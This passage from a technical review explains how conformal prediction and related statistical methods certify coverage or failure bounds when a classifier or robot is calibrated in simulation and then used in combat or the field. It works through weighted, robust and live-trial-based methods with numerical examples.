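Pournaderi (2026) removed the unknown constant in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The developer runs the weighted method at a level above the target, by a margin computed in advance from the weights. In the smoke example, the margin is 6 points, so calibrating at 96% gives 95% confidence that coverage in combat is at least 90%. The margin reaches 10 points at about 400 images, and with fewer images the certified set contains every label.

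The bound also has a margin that depends mainly on the average weight among the share α of cases in use that have the largest weights, rather than on the largest weight alone. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the cases in use, with a weight of about 21. Bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, even though missing every member of the subgroup would add only one percentage point to the miss rate. At α = 5%, the average weight among the highest-weighted cases is 5.2, and the variance in the new bound is four times smaller than the largest weight implies.

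The chi-squared divergence is the average squared weight over the simulated images, minus one. It is 2.78 in the smoke example and 0.2 in the subgroup example. Pournaderi proved that for any way of choosing the threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by an amount proportional to the square root of (1 + divergence)/n. His other 2026 paper shows that errors shrink at the usual square-root rate when the divergence is finite, even if the weights have no upper limit. If it is infinite, errors shrink more slowly and the usual corrections are invalid.

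### Rejection sampling and weighted risk control

Rejection sampling uses the same weights to discard some images at random, and the remaining images count equally. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) keeps each calibration image with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the smoke example, this keeps every smoky image and 7.4% of the clear ones, which leaves about 167 images, 60% of them smoky. Under the covariate-shift assumption, these are a random sample of combat conditions, so the developer can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to them directly.

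In this example, rejection sampling does better than Pournaderi's certificate even though it discards five-sixths of the data. With the remaining 167 images, the Clopper-Pearson bound allows 10 misses, or 6%, whereas the weighted method with its margin allows only 4%. Rejection sampling therefore has a lower threshold and produces smaller sets. It does better because it uses exact binomial probabilities, while the weighted certificate uses a more general inequality that has to hold for any distribution.

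Rejection sampling does worse when the largest weights belong to rare cases, because it still discards data in proportion to the largest weight. In the subgroup example it keeps only about 5% of the calibration set. Pournaderi compared the methods on shifts of this type, also testing versions of both with clipping, which caps the weights at a chosen maximum. With 2,000 calibration points, clipped rejection sampling gave smaller sets than the weighted certificate. With 20,000 points, the weighted certificate gave the smallest sets in seven of eight settings. Two analysts using rejection sampling on the same data can also obtain different thresholds, which is a drawback for certification.

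Weights also work for losses other than a missed label. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee under covariate shift if each loss counts in proportion to its weight and the new image contributes its weight times the largest possible loss. The loss must never grow as the sets grow, but the weights can be unbounded. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* drops the requirement on the loss but requires bounded weights. Both results guarantee only the average over calibration sets. Another method weights the losses and then tests candidate thresholds one by one, which gives confidence for the calibration set actually drawn. In Pournaderi's comparison on rare-event shifts, one version of this method gave sets 4–44% wider than the weighted certificate did. He did not test the version that its inventors prefer.

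A planner may need the full probability distribution of a position error, for example to find the chance that the error exceeds a safety margin. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to such distributions. The paper's simulations suggest that the probabilities are accurate under covariate shift, but this is still a conjecture.

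### Choosing what to simulate

A developer chooses the mix of conditions in a simulator, whereas an analyst has to estimate the mix in field data. With simulated data, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is therefore known exactly. Once the developer has settled on a forecast of combat conditions, the quantities that determine the margin are also known exactly.

The developer can also choose a mix that keeps the weights small. If the simulator produces 60% smoky images, every weight is 1 and 1,000 images have an effective size of 1,000. If the forecast is uncertain, an even mix is safer. The table gives the effective size of 1,000 simulated images for two simulated mixes and three possible levels of smoke in combat.

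| Smoke in combat | Simulator with 10% smoke | Simulator with 50% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 610 |
| 60% | 265 | 962 |
| 90% | 123 | 610 |

If the simulated images are split evenly between two conditions, no weight can exceed 2, so 1,000 images always have an effective sample size of at least 500. With k conditions in equal proportions, the minimum is 1,000/k. A developer can usually make up this loss by simulating more images, and can recompute the weights for a new forecast without running the simulator again.

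Computing the smoke weights also required only the share of images with smoke, not a comparison of pixels. A weather service or a reconnaissance report might supply that share. Tibshirani and colleagues justify this shortcut with an example from medicine. If two populations differ in ancestry, and ancestry affects a person's genes in the same way in both, the ratio of ancestry shares can replace the ratio of two distributions over thousands of genetic measurements. In another example, a hospital reports only the fraction of its patients with a certain characteristic, which is enough to compute the weights.

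Reweighting by condition corrects how often each condition appears in the simulated data, but it assumes that images within a condition have the same distribution in simulation and in combat. Simulated smoke, for example, must affect the classifier as real smoke does. If the sets miss 35% of real smoky images instead of the 15.6% measured in simulation, the miss rate in combat is about 22%, not the 10% that reweighting was meant to achieve.

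### Ratios that someone has to estimate

Forecasts and learned ratios can both be wrong. Pournaderi cites a known bound on the resulting loss of average coverage, which is half the average absolute error in the weights, and shows that the real loss can be far smaller because only errors that change the distribution of scores matter. If the developer forecasts 60% smoke and the true figure is 90%, the bound allows a loss of up to 30 percentage points. But at the corrected threshold the classifier misses 15.6% of smoky images and 1.6% of clear ones, so the miss rate rises only from 10% to about 14%.

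If the developer can give a range for each weight instead of a single value, a cautious version of the method keeps the guarantee as long as each range contains the true weight. It uses the lower end of the range for images with scores up to the threshold and the upper end for those above it. This makes the prediction sets larger.

To estimate the ratio, a developer can train a second classifier to tell simulated images from unlabelled combat images. If this classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from combat, the ratio is proportional to p/(1−p). Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on the airfoil data with logistic regression and random forests, and average coverage was 91.0% with both. But even with only five variables, the random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. The team therefore limited all probabilities to between 0.01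 and 0.99.

*Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of importance-weighted estimates may increase sharply with the number of variables, and images have many thousands. Pournaderi found problems with as few as five variables. In a simulated example where the largest true weight was about 4, a kernel estimate (a smoothing method that assumes no particular formula for the ratio) gave 36. The calculated margin for 90% coverage was 20 points, so the certified set contained every possible answer. Logistic regression worked in the same example because the true ratio had the form it assumes.

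If real photographs contain sensor noise that the simulator lacks, a good classifier can separate real from simulated images almost perfectly. Simulated images then get weights near zero, each combat image gets a huge weight, and the prediction set contains every label. This result is correct, because the simulator never produces images that match combat images at the pixel level. A weaker classifier would miss the noise and give moderate weights, so the developer would get smaller sets but no valid guarantee.

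Clipping can control extreme weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the learned ratio at a chosen maximum and calibrates at a slightly higher level to make up for the error. In Pournaderi's subgroup example, clipping the weights at 1 instead of using the true maximum of 21 lowers coverage by about one percentage point. The loss is small because only 1% of cases have large weights. It would be large in the smoke example, where 60% do.

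The overall guarantee could hold while coverage for civilian vehicles is far below 90%. A developer may therefore also want 90% coverage for each type of vehicle, which requires a separate ratio for each type. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem for signals and noise. Unlabelled data are enough to learn the overall ratio, but an unbiased estimate of the ratio within a class requires labelled data from the conditions of use.

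### Where reweighting stops

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that the simulator never produced. *KMM-CP* (2026) includes what statisticians call overlap among the conditions of its coverage theorem, meaning that any kind of input that can occur in use must also have a chance of occurring in the calibration data. Suppose that 10% of combat images contain snow and the simulator has no snow. The true weights of clear and smoky images all shrink by the same factor, which cancels, so the threshold is the same as if snow did not exist. If the prediction sets miss every snowy image and 10% of the others, coverage is 81%, and the problem cannot be detected from the calibration data. A system that could recognise snow could give snowy images infinite weight and return every label for them.

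Conditional shift is a harder problem, because the weights are based on the assumption that it is absent. An image of an inflatable tank gets the same weight as an identical image of a real one. In principle, a developer could simulate decoys and weight them by their expected share, because the general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues allows the weight to depend on the label as well as the image. But the developer would have to know that share and what the decoys look like, and the enemy can change the number of decoys after calibration.

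*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the failure rate in use that account for both the error in the weights and the size of the conditional shift. The bounds show how much a given conditional shift can affect the failure rate, but without labels from combat, the user has to assume the size of that shift.

A developer who has a few labelled field images can test these assumptions. Pournaderi compares the weighted distribution of simulated scores with the distribution of scores on the field images. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the weights are wrong or the relation between image and label has changed. Agreement does not prove that the weights are right or that the relation is unchanged, and the test is weak when there are few labelled images. With 1,000 simulated images and 50 labelled field images, a test of this kind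 rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the two distributions is at least about 20 percentage points. It would probably miss a shift that cut coverage from 90% to 80%.

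## Assuming a limit on the gap and widening the bound

Reweighting requires the developer to know how combat differs from the simulator, but robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how much it differs. The developer widens the prediction sets until their coverage guarantee holds for every distribution within this limit, called the radius. Smoke, decoys, badly drawn shadows and an unexpected mix of vehicles all count toward the same limit, so nobody has to predict which of them will occur.

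*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta et al., 2020) argues for this approach over reweighting because likelihood ratios are hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions, and because pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift. A developer who is wrong about what will change, but right about how much can change, keeps the guarantee. However, the sets have to be large enough for the worst distribution within the radius, and combat may be much milder than that. The guarantee also depends on the radius being right, and whether anyone can justify a radius without combat data is a separate dispute.

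### Total variation distance

The simplest radius uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε = 0.05, the probability of any event in combat is within five percentage points of its probability in the simulator.

Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the true label's score is no larger than the threshold. For any threshold that calibration produces, coverage in combat is at most ε below coverage in the simulator. Ordinary calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α in the simulator, so it gives at least 1 − α − ε in combat. To guarantee at least 1 − α in combat, the developer calibrates at 1 − α + ε.

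With n calibration images and the k-th smallest score as the threshold, the guarantee is

> coverage in combat ≥ k/(n+1) − ε

For the vehicle classifier, with 1,000 simulated images, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the developer needs k/1,001 to be at least 0.95. The smallest such k is 951, so the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 951st. Only 49 simulated images can score above it, compared with 99 under ordinary calibration.

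The method stops working when ε reaches α. At ε = 0.099 the developer can still use the 1,000th score, the worst in the calibration set. At ε = 0.1 the required k is 1,001, but there are only 1,000 scores, so the prediction set must contain every label. Choosing a different threshold would not help, because at a distance of 0.1, a tenth of the simulated cases could be replaced by cases whose true label scores worse than any threshold the developer picks. Coverage is then below 90% if the threshold misses even one in a million of the simulated cases.

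Underestimating the radius can reduce coverage only by a limited amount. If the developer assumes 0.05 and the true distance is 0.08, coverage is still at least 87%.

The spacecraft photographs show how conservative a bound based on total variation distance can be. At a 70% target, the sets covered only 1.5% of the Sunlamp photographs, so the two distributions of scores were at least 0.68 apart. A developer who assumed a radius that large would have had to return every possible pose for any target above about 32%. Yet sets calibrated at 95%, with no allowance for a gap, reached their target on the photographs. Most of the scores had moved, but not very far, and total variation distance depends on how many cases move, regardless of how far.

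### Worst-case quantiles for other distances

Cauchois and colleagues solve the problem for a large family of distances, the f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, over the calibration distribution, of a convex function f of the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. Because f is zero when the ratio is 1, the divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The best-known examples are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which also determines how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size.

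Their main step reduces the problem to two biased coins. Suppose that a threshold covers a share β of simulated images and a share z of combat images. If the full distributions are within the radius, then a coin that lands heads with probability β and one that lands heads with probability z are also within the radius. The smallest z that satisfies this condition is the worst-case coverage, and it depends only on β, the radius and f. For a chi-squared divergence of at most D, the condition is (z − β)² ≤ D × β(1 − β), so

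> worst-case coverage = β − √(D × β(1 − β))

The developer then finds the β at which the worst case equals the target. The threshold is still an ordinary quantile of the simulated scores, but at a higher level. Cauchois and colleagues also show how coverage declines if the true divergence exceeds the assumed one.

This table applies both distances to the 1,000 simulated images, with a 90% target in combat.

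| Assumed limit on the gap | Threshold | Simulated scores allowed above it |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 901st score | 99 |
| Total variation 0.01 | 911th | 89 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 951st | 49 |
| Total variation 0.09 | 991st | 9 |
| Total variation 0.10 or more | none | every label in the set |
| Chi-squared 0.01 | 928th | 72 |
| Chi-squared 0.2 | 974th | 26 |
| Chi-squared 2.78 | 998th | 2 |

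The last row is the smoke example. For the same change, weighted conformal prediction sets a threshold that about 30 of the 1,000 simulated images exceed. Only two exceed the robust method's threshold, because that method doesn't use the cause of the shift and so has to protect against every shift of the same size, including one that makes the images hardest to classify more common.

With enough simulated images, the chi-squared method always gives an answer, even for shifts whose total variation distance is far above α. It can do so because its assumption is stronger. A total variation limit allows a few combat images to be unlike anything in the simulator. The chi-squared divergence is infinite in that case, so if the simulator has no snow, any finite radius on the images rules out snow in combat.

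Cauchois and colleagues tested the chi-squared version on new images that other researchers had collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a 95% target, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a 90% target. The robust sets covered more in both cases and were not much larger. Cauchois and colleagues set the radius by searching for groups of calibration images with poor coverage, and three search methods gave similar results. The tests are encouraging, but two sets of photographs collected by the same procedure probably differ much less than simulated and battlefield data do.

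In another experiment, they reweighted the test data of nine regression problems to create shifts of various sizes and used a radius of 0.01 for all of them. The robust intervals raised average coverage above 95% on five problems where the ordinary intervals had fallen short, but not on every problem. One of the five, a set of airfoil noise measurements, had a divergence of 3.65. The robust intervals can therefore keep their coverage well beyond the radius if the actual shift is not the worst one, but this is not guaranteed.

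### Why the limit can apply to scores instead of images

Simulated and real images may differ in many ways that do not matter to the classifier. For example, sensor noise that the simulator lacks can raise the total variation distance between the two image distributions to its maximum of 1, even if the noise never changes the classifier's output.

Coverage depends on the images only through the nonconformity score, a single number computed from an image and its label. By the data processing inequality, computing the score can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it. A limit on the distance between two distributions of labelled images therefore also holds for their scores, and the distance between the scores may be far smaller. Scores are also much easier to compare, because a few hundred labelled examples give a usable picture of how one number is distributed,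 while no realistic number of examples would do so for a million pixels.

A radius on scores has two drawbacks. Like the losses measured on the spacecraft photographs, it is specific to one classifier and one score, so it does not carry over to a retrained classifier. It also does not directly describe physical conditions. An engineer may have a view on how much smoke to expect, but hardly anyone has an intuition about how one minus a neural network's probability for the true label is distributed.

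### Small changes to every image, large changes to a few

A simulator that draws every shadow slightly wrong changes nearly every score by a small amount. The total variation distance is then close to its maximum, as it was with the spacecraft. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of distributions with two limits instead of one. Every score may move by up to δ, and a share ε of the cases may also change arbitrarily. When ε is zero, the set is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. When δ is zero, it is the total variation ball.

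The worst-case threshold is the quantile at level 1 − α + ε, as before, plus δ. Suppose the 951st score of the vehicle classifier is 0.90, and the developer allows for arbitrary changes to 5% of the scores and a shift of up to 0.03 in the rest. The threshold becomes 0.93, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07 instead of 0.10. Unlike a chi-squared radius, these limits allow for combat images that the simulator could never produce, as long as their share is at most ε.

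To turn a limit on images into a limit on scores, the developer needs to know how much the score can change when the image changes. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if changing the image by one unit changes the score by at most k units, then a limit of δ on images becomes a limit of kδ on scores. In their experiments the best provable k was too loose to be useful, so they set k = 2 because it worked, which means the coverage guarantee no longer follows from the limit on images. The resulting sets kept at least 90% coverage under added pixel noise and up to 5% corrupted labels, on handwritten digits and on everyday photographs. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew.

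They also tested on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at new locations. Some combinations of ε (up to 2%) and δ gave 90% coverage with sets of about 7 of the 182 possible labels. The team found these combinations by computing coverage on labelled test images, so the experiment shows that this family of limits can describe a real change of scene, but not that a developer could have picked the right combination beforehand.

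*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction for small movements also works with the stronger guarantee for the one calibration set a developer has. If simulated and combat scores can be paired so that no pair differs by more than δ, then adding δ to a threshold that gives 90% coverage in simulation with 95% confidence gives the same coverage and confidence in combat. For the vehicle classifier, the combat threshold is the 940th score plus δ.

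Long and colleagues compare the two corrections in general. Calibrating at a higher level moves the threshold up the list of scores. Moving up fifty places makes almost no difference to the threshold if the scores near it are close together, but raises it sharply if they are far apart. Adding δ raises it by the same amount in either case. A total variation limit therefore suits a simulator that is accurate except for some missing situations, while a limit on movement suits one that is slightly wrong everywhere. If the score cannot exceed 1, the second correction can also let every label pass. This happens, for example, when the 940th score is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, because the threshold becomes 1.

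### Reweighting what can be seen and bounding the rest

A single radius must cover all differences between simulation and combat, including those the developer could measure from unlabelled images, such as the amount of smoke. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, handle the covariate shift with the weights of weighted conformal prediction and use a radius only for the conditional shift.

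Suppose the developer in the smoke example also allows for a total variation distance of 0.05 between the true labels of identical-looking images in simulation and in combat. The developer then runs weighted calibration at 95% instead of 90%. For a smoky new image, the weight above the threshold may be at most 5% of the total of 1,006, or about 50. The new image uses 6 of these, which leaves room above the threshold for at most seven of the 100 smoky calibration images. The sets grow but remain finite. A single limit on the distance between simulated and combat images would have to be at least 0.5 because of the smoke alone, and at a 90% target it would put every label in the set.

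Ai and Ren compared the methods on simulated data with 50 input variables and a 90% target. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 90% of cases because neither allows for conditional shift. The single-radius method of Cauchois and colleagues covered far too much and often gave intervals of infinite length. The combined method came close to 90% when its radius matched the true conditional shift, and stayed reasonably close when the radius was too large. The methods ranked the same way on three real or partly real datasets with an 80% target, including one where an income predictor was moved from New York to South Dakota.

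The theorem requires the limit to hold for practically every input, so decoys of a single vehicle type can make it too large to use. If a quarter of apparent tanks are inflatable, the label distribution shifts by 0.25 for images that look like tanks and not at all for those that look like trucks. A limit that holds for every image must then be at least 0.25, which exceeds α. For total variation distance, the argument also works with the average over images, because coverage on each image falls by at most that image's distance. If a fifth of combat images look like tanks, the average is 0.05, and the 95% calibration is enough for the developer to promise 90% coverage overall, though the sets might still miss every decoy.

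*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) uses weights that the developer fixes without looking at the data, rather than estimates of likelihood ratios. Calibration examples that are probably closer to the conditions of use get more weight. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of how much swapping each calibration example with the new one would change the distribution of the data, measured in total variation. For independent examples, that change is at most twice the total variation distance between the example's source and combat, because the swap affects two positions.

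Suppose a calibration set has 900 images from an old simulator that is within 0.10 of combat in total variation distance, and 100 from a new one that is within 0.03. With equal weights and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is about 71%. Giving each old image a tenth of the weight of a new one raises the guarantee to about 77%. Using only the new images raises it to 84%, but the threshold then depends on just 100 scores. When all the calibration images come from one simulator, the direct argument for total variation distance gives a better bound, because it subtracts ε from the coverage instead of 2ε. The weighted theorem is useful when the calibration set has several sources or was gathered while conditions were drifting.

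### Limits on the gap for planners and whole runs

For a planner, each example is naturally a whole run rather than a single image, and the same theorems apply once each run has a score. Runtime verification, which Long and colleagues list among the established uses of conformal prediction in autonomous systems, checks during a run whether the system is about to break a requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "stay at least 50 metres from the hospital throughout, and reach the release point within 60 seconds". The logic also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. A run whose closest approach to the hospital is 62 metres has a margin of 12 metres on that part.

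A monitor predicts the rest of the run and has to allow for errors in the prediction. There are two main designs.

- The direct design calibrates the margin itself. The score of a simulated run is the predicted margin minus the actual one. If the 951st of 1,000 scores is 15 metres, and combat is within a total variation distance of 0.05, the actual margin is no more than 15 metres below the predicted one in at least 90% of runs. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted margin is below 15 metres.
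- The indirect design calibrates the predicted positions. The score is the largest position error over all future moments, after dividing each error by its typical size at that moment. This gives a tube around the predicted path, and the monitor checks the requirement against every path inside the tube. It can show when and where a violation might occur, but it raises more false alarms because the worst path in the tube may be one that the vehicle would never take.

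Each design reduces a run to one score, so the developer corrects for the gap only once per run, however many moments the requirement covers. The 90% guarantee applies to all runs together, not to the runs that the monitor clears taken separately. If the monitor clears half of all runs, up to 20% of the cleared runs could break the requirement without violating the guarantee.

The radius must also cover the whole run, and small differences at each step add up. If each step, given everything that came before it, is within 0.001 of the simulator in total variation distance, then a run of 100 steps is within 0.1. At α = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 is already too large for any guarantee, even though no single step looks badly simulated.

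Vincent and colleagues bound a robot's performance from simulated runs by assuming that the simulator is exact. They can relax this assumption with a one-sided limit on the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose each run has a score that is higher when the robot does worse, such as the distance by which it misses its goal. Under the limit, for any score, the share of real runs at or below that score is at most ε smaller than the share of simulated runs. Reality may be better than the simulator by any amount. This is a weaker assumption than a total variation limit, and it is sufficient for every bound on how bad performance can be. It also gives developers a reason to make simulators pessimistic. A simulator with worse weather and noisier sensors than any real battlefield may be far from reality in total variation distance and still have a one-sided gap close to zero.

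Some bounds follow directly:

- The cost that 90% of real runs stay below is at most the cost that 90% + ε of simulated runs stay below. With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.05, that is again the 951st.
- The average cost rises by at most ε times the largest possible cost. If simulated runs miss by 4 metres on average and no run can miss by more than 50, the real average is at most 6.5 metres.
- The failure probability rises by at most ε. After 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1.1% if ε is 0.01, and further simulated runs can never bring it below 1%.

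These limits describe the gap as one number for all situations. A simulation-gap function instead gives, for each vehicle state and command, the largest possible difference between the next state that the model predicts and the one that the real vehicle reaches. The function can be small in level flight and large in a tight turn near the ground, and a planner can use it to avoid regions where the model is inaccurate.

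How much a gap at each step matters depends on the controller, and a good feedback controller makes an imperfect simulator much more useful. Suppose each step adds at most 0.1 metres of position error. Over 20 steps, the total error is at most 2 metres if the errors simply add up, and at most about 5.7 metres if each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%. If the controller halves the existing error at every step, the total never exceeds 0.2 metres.

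If the function holds in every state, each real run stays within a known distance of a simulated one, so the developer adds δ to the threshold. For example, the robot in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues had to come within 0.6 units of two locations. If its sensor errors stay below C = 0.4 in simulation and can be 0.05 larger in reality, the planner has to bring the robot within 0.15 units of each sensed location instead of 0.2. If C + δ exceeds 0.6, no plan qualifies, and the robot has to stay where it is. If the function may be wrong in a share ε of runs, the two limits of Aolaritei and colleagues apply, and the developer also raises the calibration level by ε.

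## Taking the guarantee from live trials and using simulation to tighten it

Weighted and robust conformal prediction both depend on a claim about the simulator. If the claim is wrong, the bound may be false, and nothing in the output would show it. A developer can instead take the guarantee from live trials and use simulation only to tighten the bound. A poor simulator then wastes money and leaves the bound wide, but the bound still holds. The main attraction is probably that a safety board can accept the bound without judging how realistic the simulator is.

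Live trials give a bound without any simulation. By the formula for a clean record, 30 independent trials without a failure bound the failure probability at 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 30 raises the bound to about 15%, and a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials. Few programmes can run that many, so the aim is to get a tighter bound from the trials they can run.

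### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trustworthy measurements with many predictions that are easy to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and compared it with treating the predictions as measurements, which gave an interval that missed the true value in every application tested.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to robots, with simulated runs as the predictions. Their version, SureSim, gives an interval for a system's average score, where each run scores between 0 and 1. For a weapon, the score could be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and the procedure would be:

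1. Draw several thousand scenarios at random from the conditions of the range.
2. Build a copy of each scenario in the simulator and run the system there.
3. Pick 60 of the scenarios at random and run them live as well.
4. Average the simulated scores over all scenarios, then add the average of (live score − simulated score) over the 60 pairs.

Suppose the weapon hits in 90% of all simulated runs. In the 60 pairs, it hits 53 times in simulation and 45 times live. The correction is −8/60, or about −13 percentage points, so the estimate is 77%. The simulator's bias cancels on average because the pairs cover the same kinds of scenario as the full set of simulated runs. A simulator that scores every run as a hit is useless but does no harm, because the estimate is then 100% minus 25 points, which equals the live result of 75%.

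The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the difference between live and simulated scores varies from pair to pair. Simulation helps only if this difference varies less than the live scores. If live and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5 for simulation to help.

Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers on a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in a box. One, a diffusion policy, had learned to handle a single object. The other, π0, is a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Another 2,100 objects existed only in simulation. Each 90% confidence interval used 60 pairs.

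| Test | Correlation of live and simulated scores | Average live score | Variance of live scores | Variance of the difference | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, adding simulation to the live trials reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation could not narrow it much further, because the 60 pairs set a minimum width. In the second test, the team drew up to 50,000 simulated runs by reusing objects, and SureSim's interval reached that minimum within 5,000 runs.

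The arm in the last row is the closest to a reliable weapon. It nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. If a system fails in 2% of live runs and 2% of simulated ones, the difference between live and simulated scores varies less than the live scores only if the simulator also fails in more than half of the scenarios where the live system fails. In 30 paired runs, such a system has about a 55% chance of no live failures, in which case the tester could not check the overlap.

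Simulation can still make a SureSim interval false in one way. The theorem assumes that the paired scenarios and the additional simulated ones come from the same distribution. Suppose the simulator is perfect, and the weapon hits 95% of the time in clear air and 55% in smoke. If a tenth of the range scenarios have smoke, the true hit rate on the range is 91%. If the additional simulated scenarios are all clear, the simulated average is close to 95%, and the method doesn't correct it because the paired real and simulated results match. Badithela and colleagues met the assumption only approximately, since their additional objects came from a public collection. They removed unsuitable objects and checked that the simulated scores of the two groups had similar distributions.

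The SureSim paper also tested control variates, a rival method that uses the measured correlation between live and simulated scores to shrink the interval. On artificial data with known averages, control variates fell short of its promised coverage in some settings as the amount of simulated data grew, and those were the settings where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's. The method estimates a variance from the pairs of live and simulated scores, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. A tester with real data could not tell that this had happened.

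### Letting simulators choose the bets

Pairing requires recreating every live trial in simulation, which may be impossible when wind, terrain or the target's behaviour is hard to reconstruct. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids this requirement by using simulators only to decide how to bet on live outcomes.

The quantity of interest is again an average between 0 and 1, such as the failure probability. The tester tries to refute every possible value of it by betting against each one with imaginary money, starting with a wealth of 1 per value. The procedure is:

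1. Run each simulator in a bank of them, for example copies with different friction or sensor noise, and record the mean and variance of its scores. Give all the simulators equal weight.
2. Before each live trial, average the means and variances using the current weights. This gives a forecast with mean m and variance v.
3. For each candidate value μ, compute the stake below. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressively to bet, and a cap on the stake keeps the wealth above zero whatever happens.

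> stake = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

4. Run the live trial, observe the score y, and multiply the wealth for each candidate by 1 + stake × (y − μ).
5. Reject every candidate whose wealth has reached 20, which is 1/0.05. The interval runs from the lowest remaining candidate to the highest.
6. Increase the weights of the simulators whose forecasts made y more likely, and return to step 2.

Suppose the tester is checking a candidate failure probability of 20% and the simulators forecast 5%. With κ = 1, the stake reaches its cap, and each live success multiplies the wealth by almost 1.25. After 14 successes in a row, the wealth passes 20 and the tester rejects 20%. If every simulator wrongly forecast 50%, each success would instead multiply the wealth by about 0.82. After 14 successes, the wealth would be 0.07 and 20% would still be in the interval. The tester would miss a chance to narrow the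 interval, but the bad forecast would not exclude any value that might be true.

If μ is the true average, then y − μ averages zero, so the bet is fair at any stake the tester fixes before seeing the outcome. By Ville's inequality, wealth from fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore contains the true average throughout the campaign with at least 95% probability. The tester can look at the interval after every trial and stop at any time, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound holds only for a number of trials fixed in advance.

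Chen and Weng also analysed when the interval is narrow. The bank should contain at least one simulator whose mean and variance are close to the real ones, and the penalty for adding more simulators grows only with the logarithm of their number. If one simulator is clearly better than the rest, its weight grows quickly and a small bank is enough. Unlike in SureSim, the simulator doesn't have to predict individual trials.

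The comparison covers four kinds of data: artificial scores with known averages, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot following joystick commands, recorded runs of a mobile robot arm on a peg-in-hole task from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a Unitree Go2 four-legged robot struck by a swinging steel ball. Averaged over nine baselines, the new intervals were 51.6% ± 16% narrower. They were 32.3% ± 8% narrower with at most 30 live samples and 10% ± 3% narrower with at most ten.

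Chen and Weng do not list the nine baselines, but the existing methods they describe include the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein inequalities, a betting method that uses only live data, a sequential t-test, and a method from Vincent and colleagues that assumes a one-sided gap. They left the ordinary t-test and the z-test out of the average because neither guarantees coverage, and they left out SureSim because it suited only the humanoid task.

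In a pass-or-fail test with 30 trials and no failures, the Hoeffding formula they give allows a failure rate of up to about 25%. Half of that is still worse than the 9.5% bound from Clopper-Pearson, which is not among the methods they describe. The reported gains are therefore more relevant to graded scores, such as tracking error, than to pass-or-fail records with no failures.

The gains also depend less on physical simulation than the method's name suggests. The peg-in-hole and steel-ball recordings came without matching simulators, so Chen and Weng used synthetic banks, collections of made-up score distributions, one of which has 756 members. The intervals still narrowed, probably because a dense bank usually includes a distribution with about the right mean and variance. On the humanoid task, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well as the much larger synthetic banks and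 narrowed the interval faster in the early trials. The worst bank they tried, seven distributions with a built-in bias, still cut the width by 22.9% on average, but with a spread of ±60%, so it probably gave wider intervals than some baselines on some tasks.

### Enlarging a small calibration set

A shortage of live data also limits prediction sets. At a 95% coverage target, calibration needs at least 19 labelled images. If the developer of the vehicle classifier has a thousand simulated images but only 15 live ones from a range campaign, the live data alone cannot give a useful prediction set.

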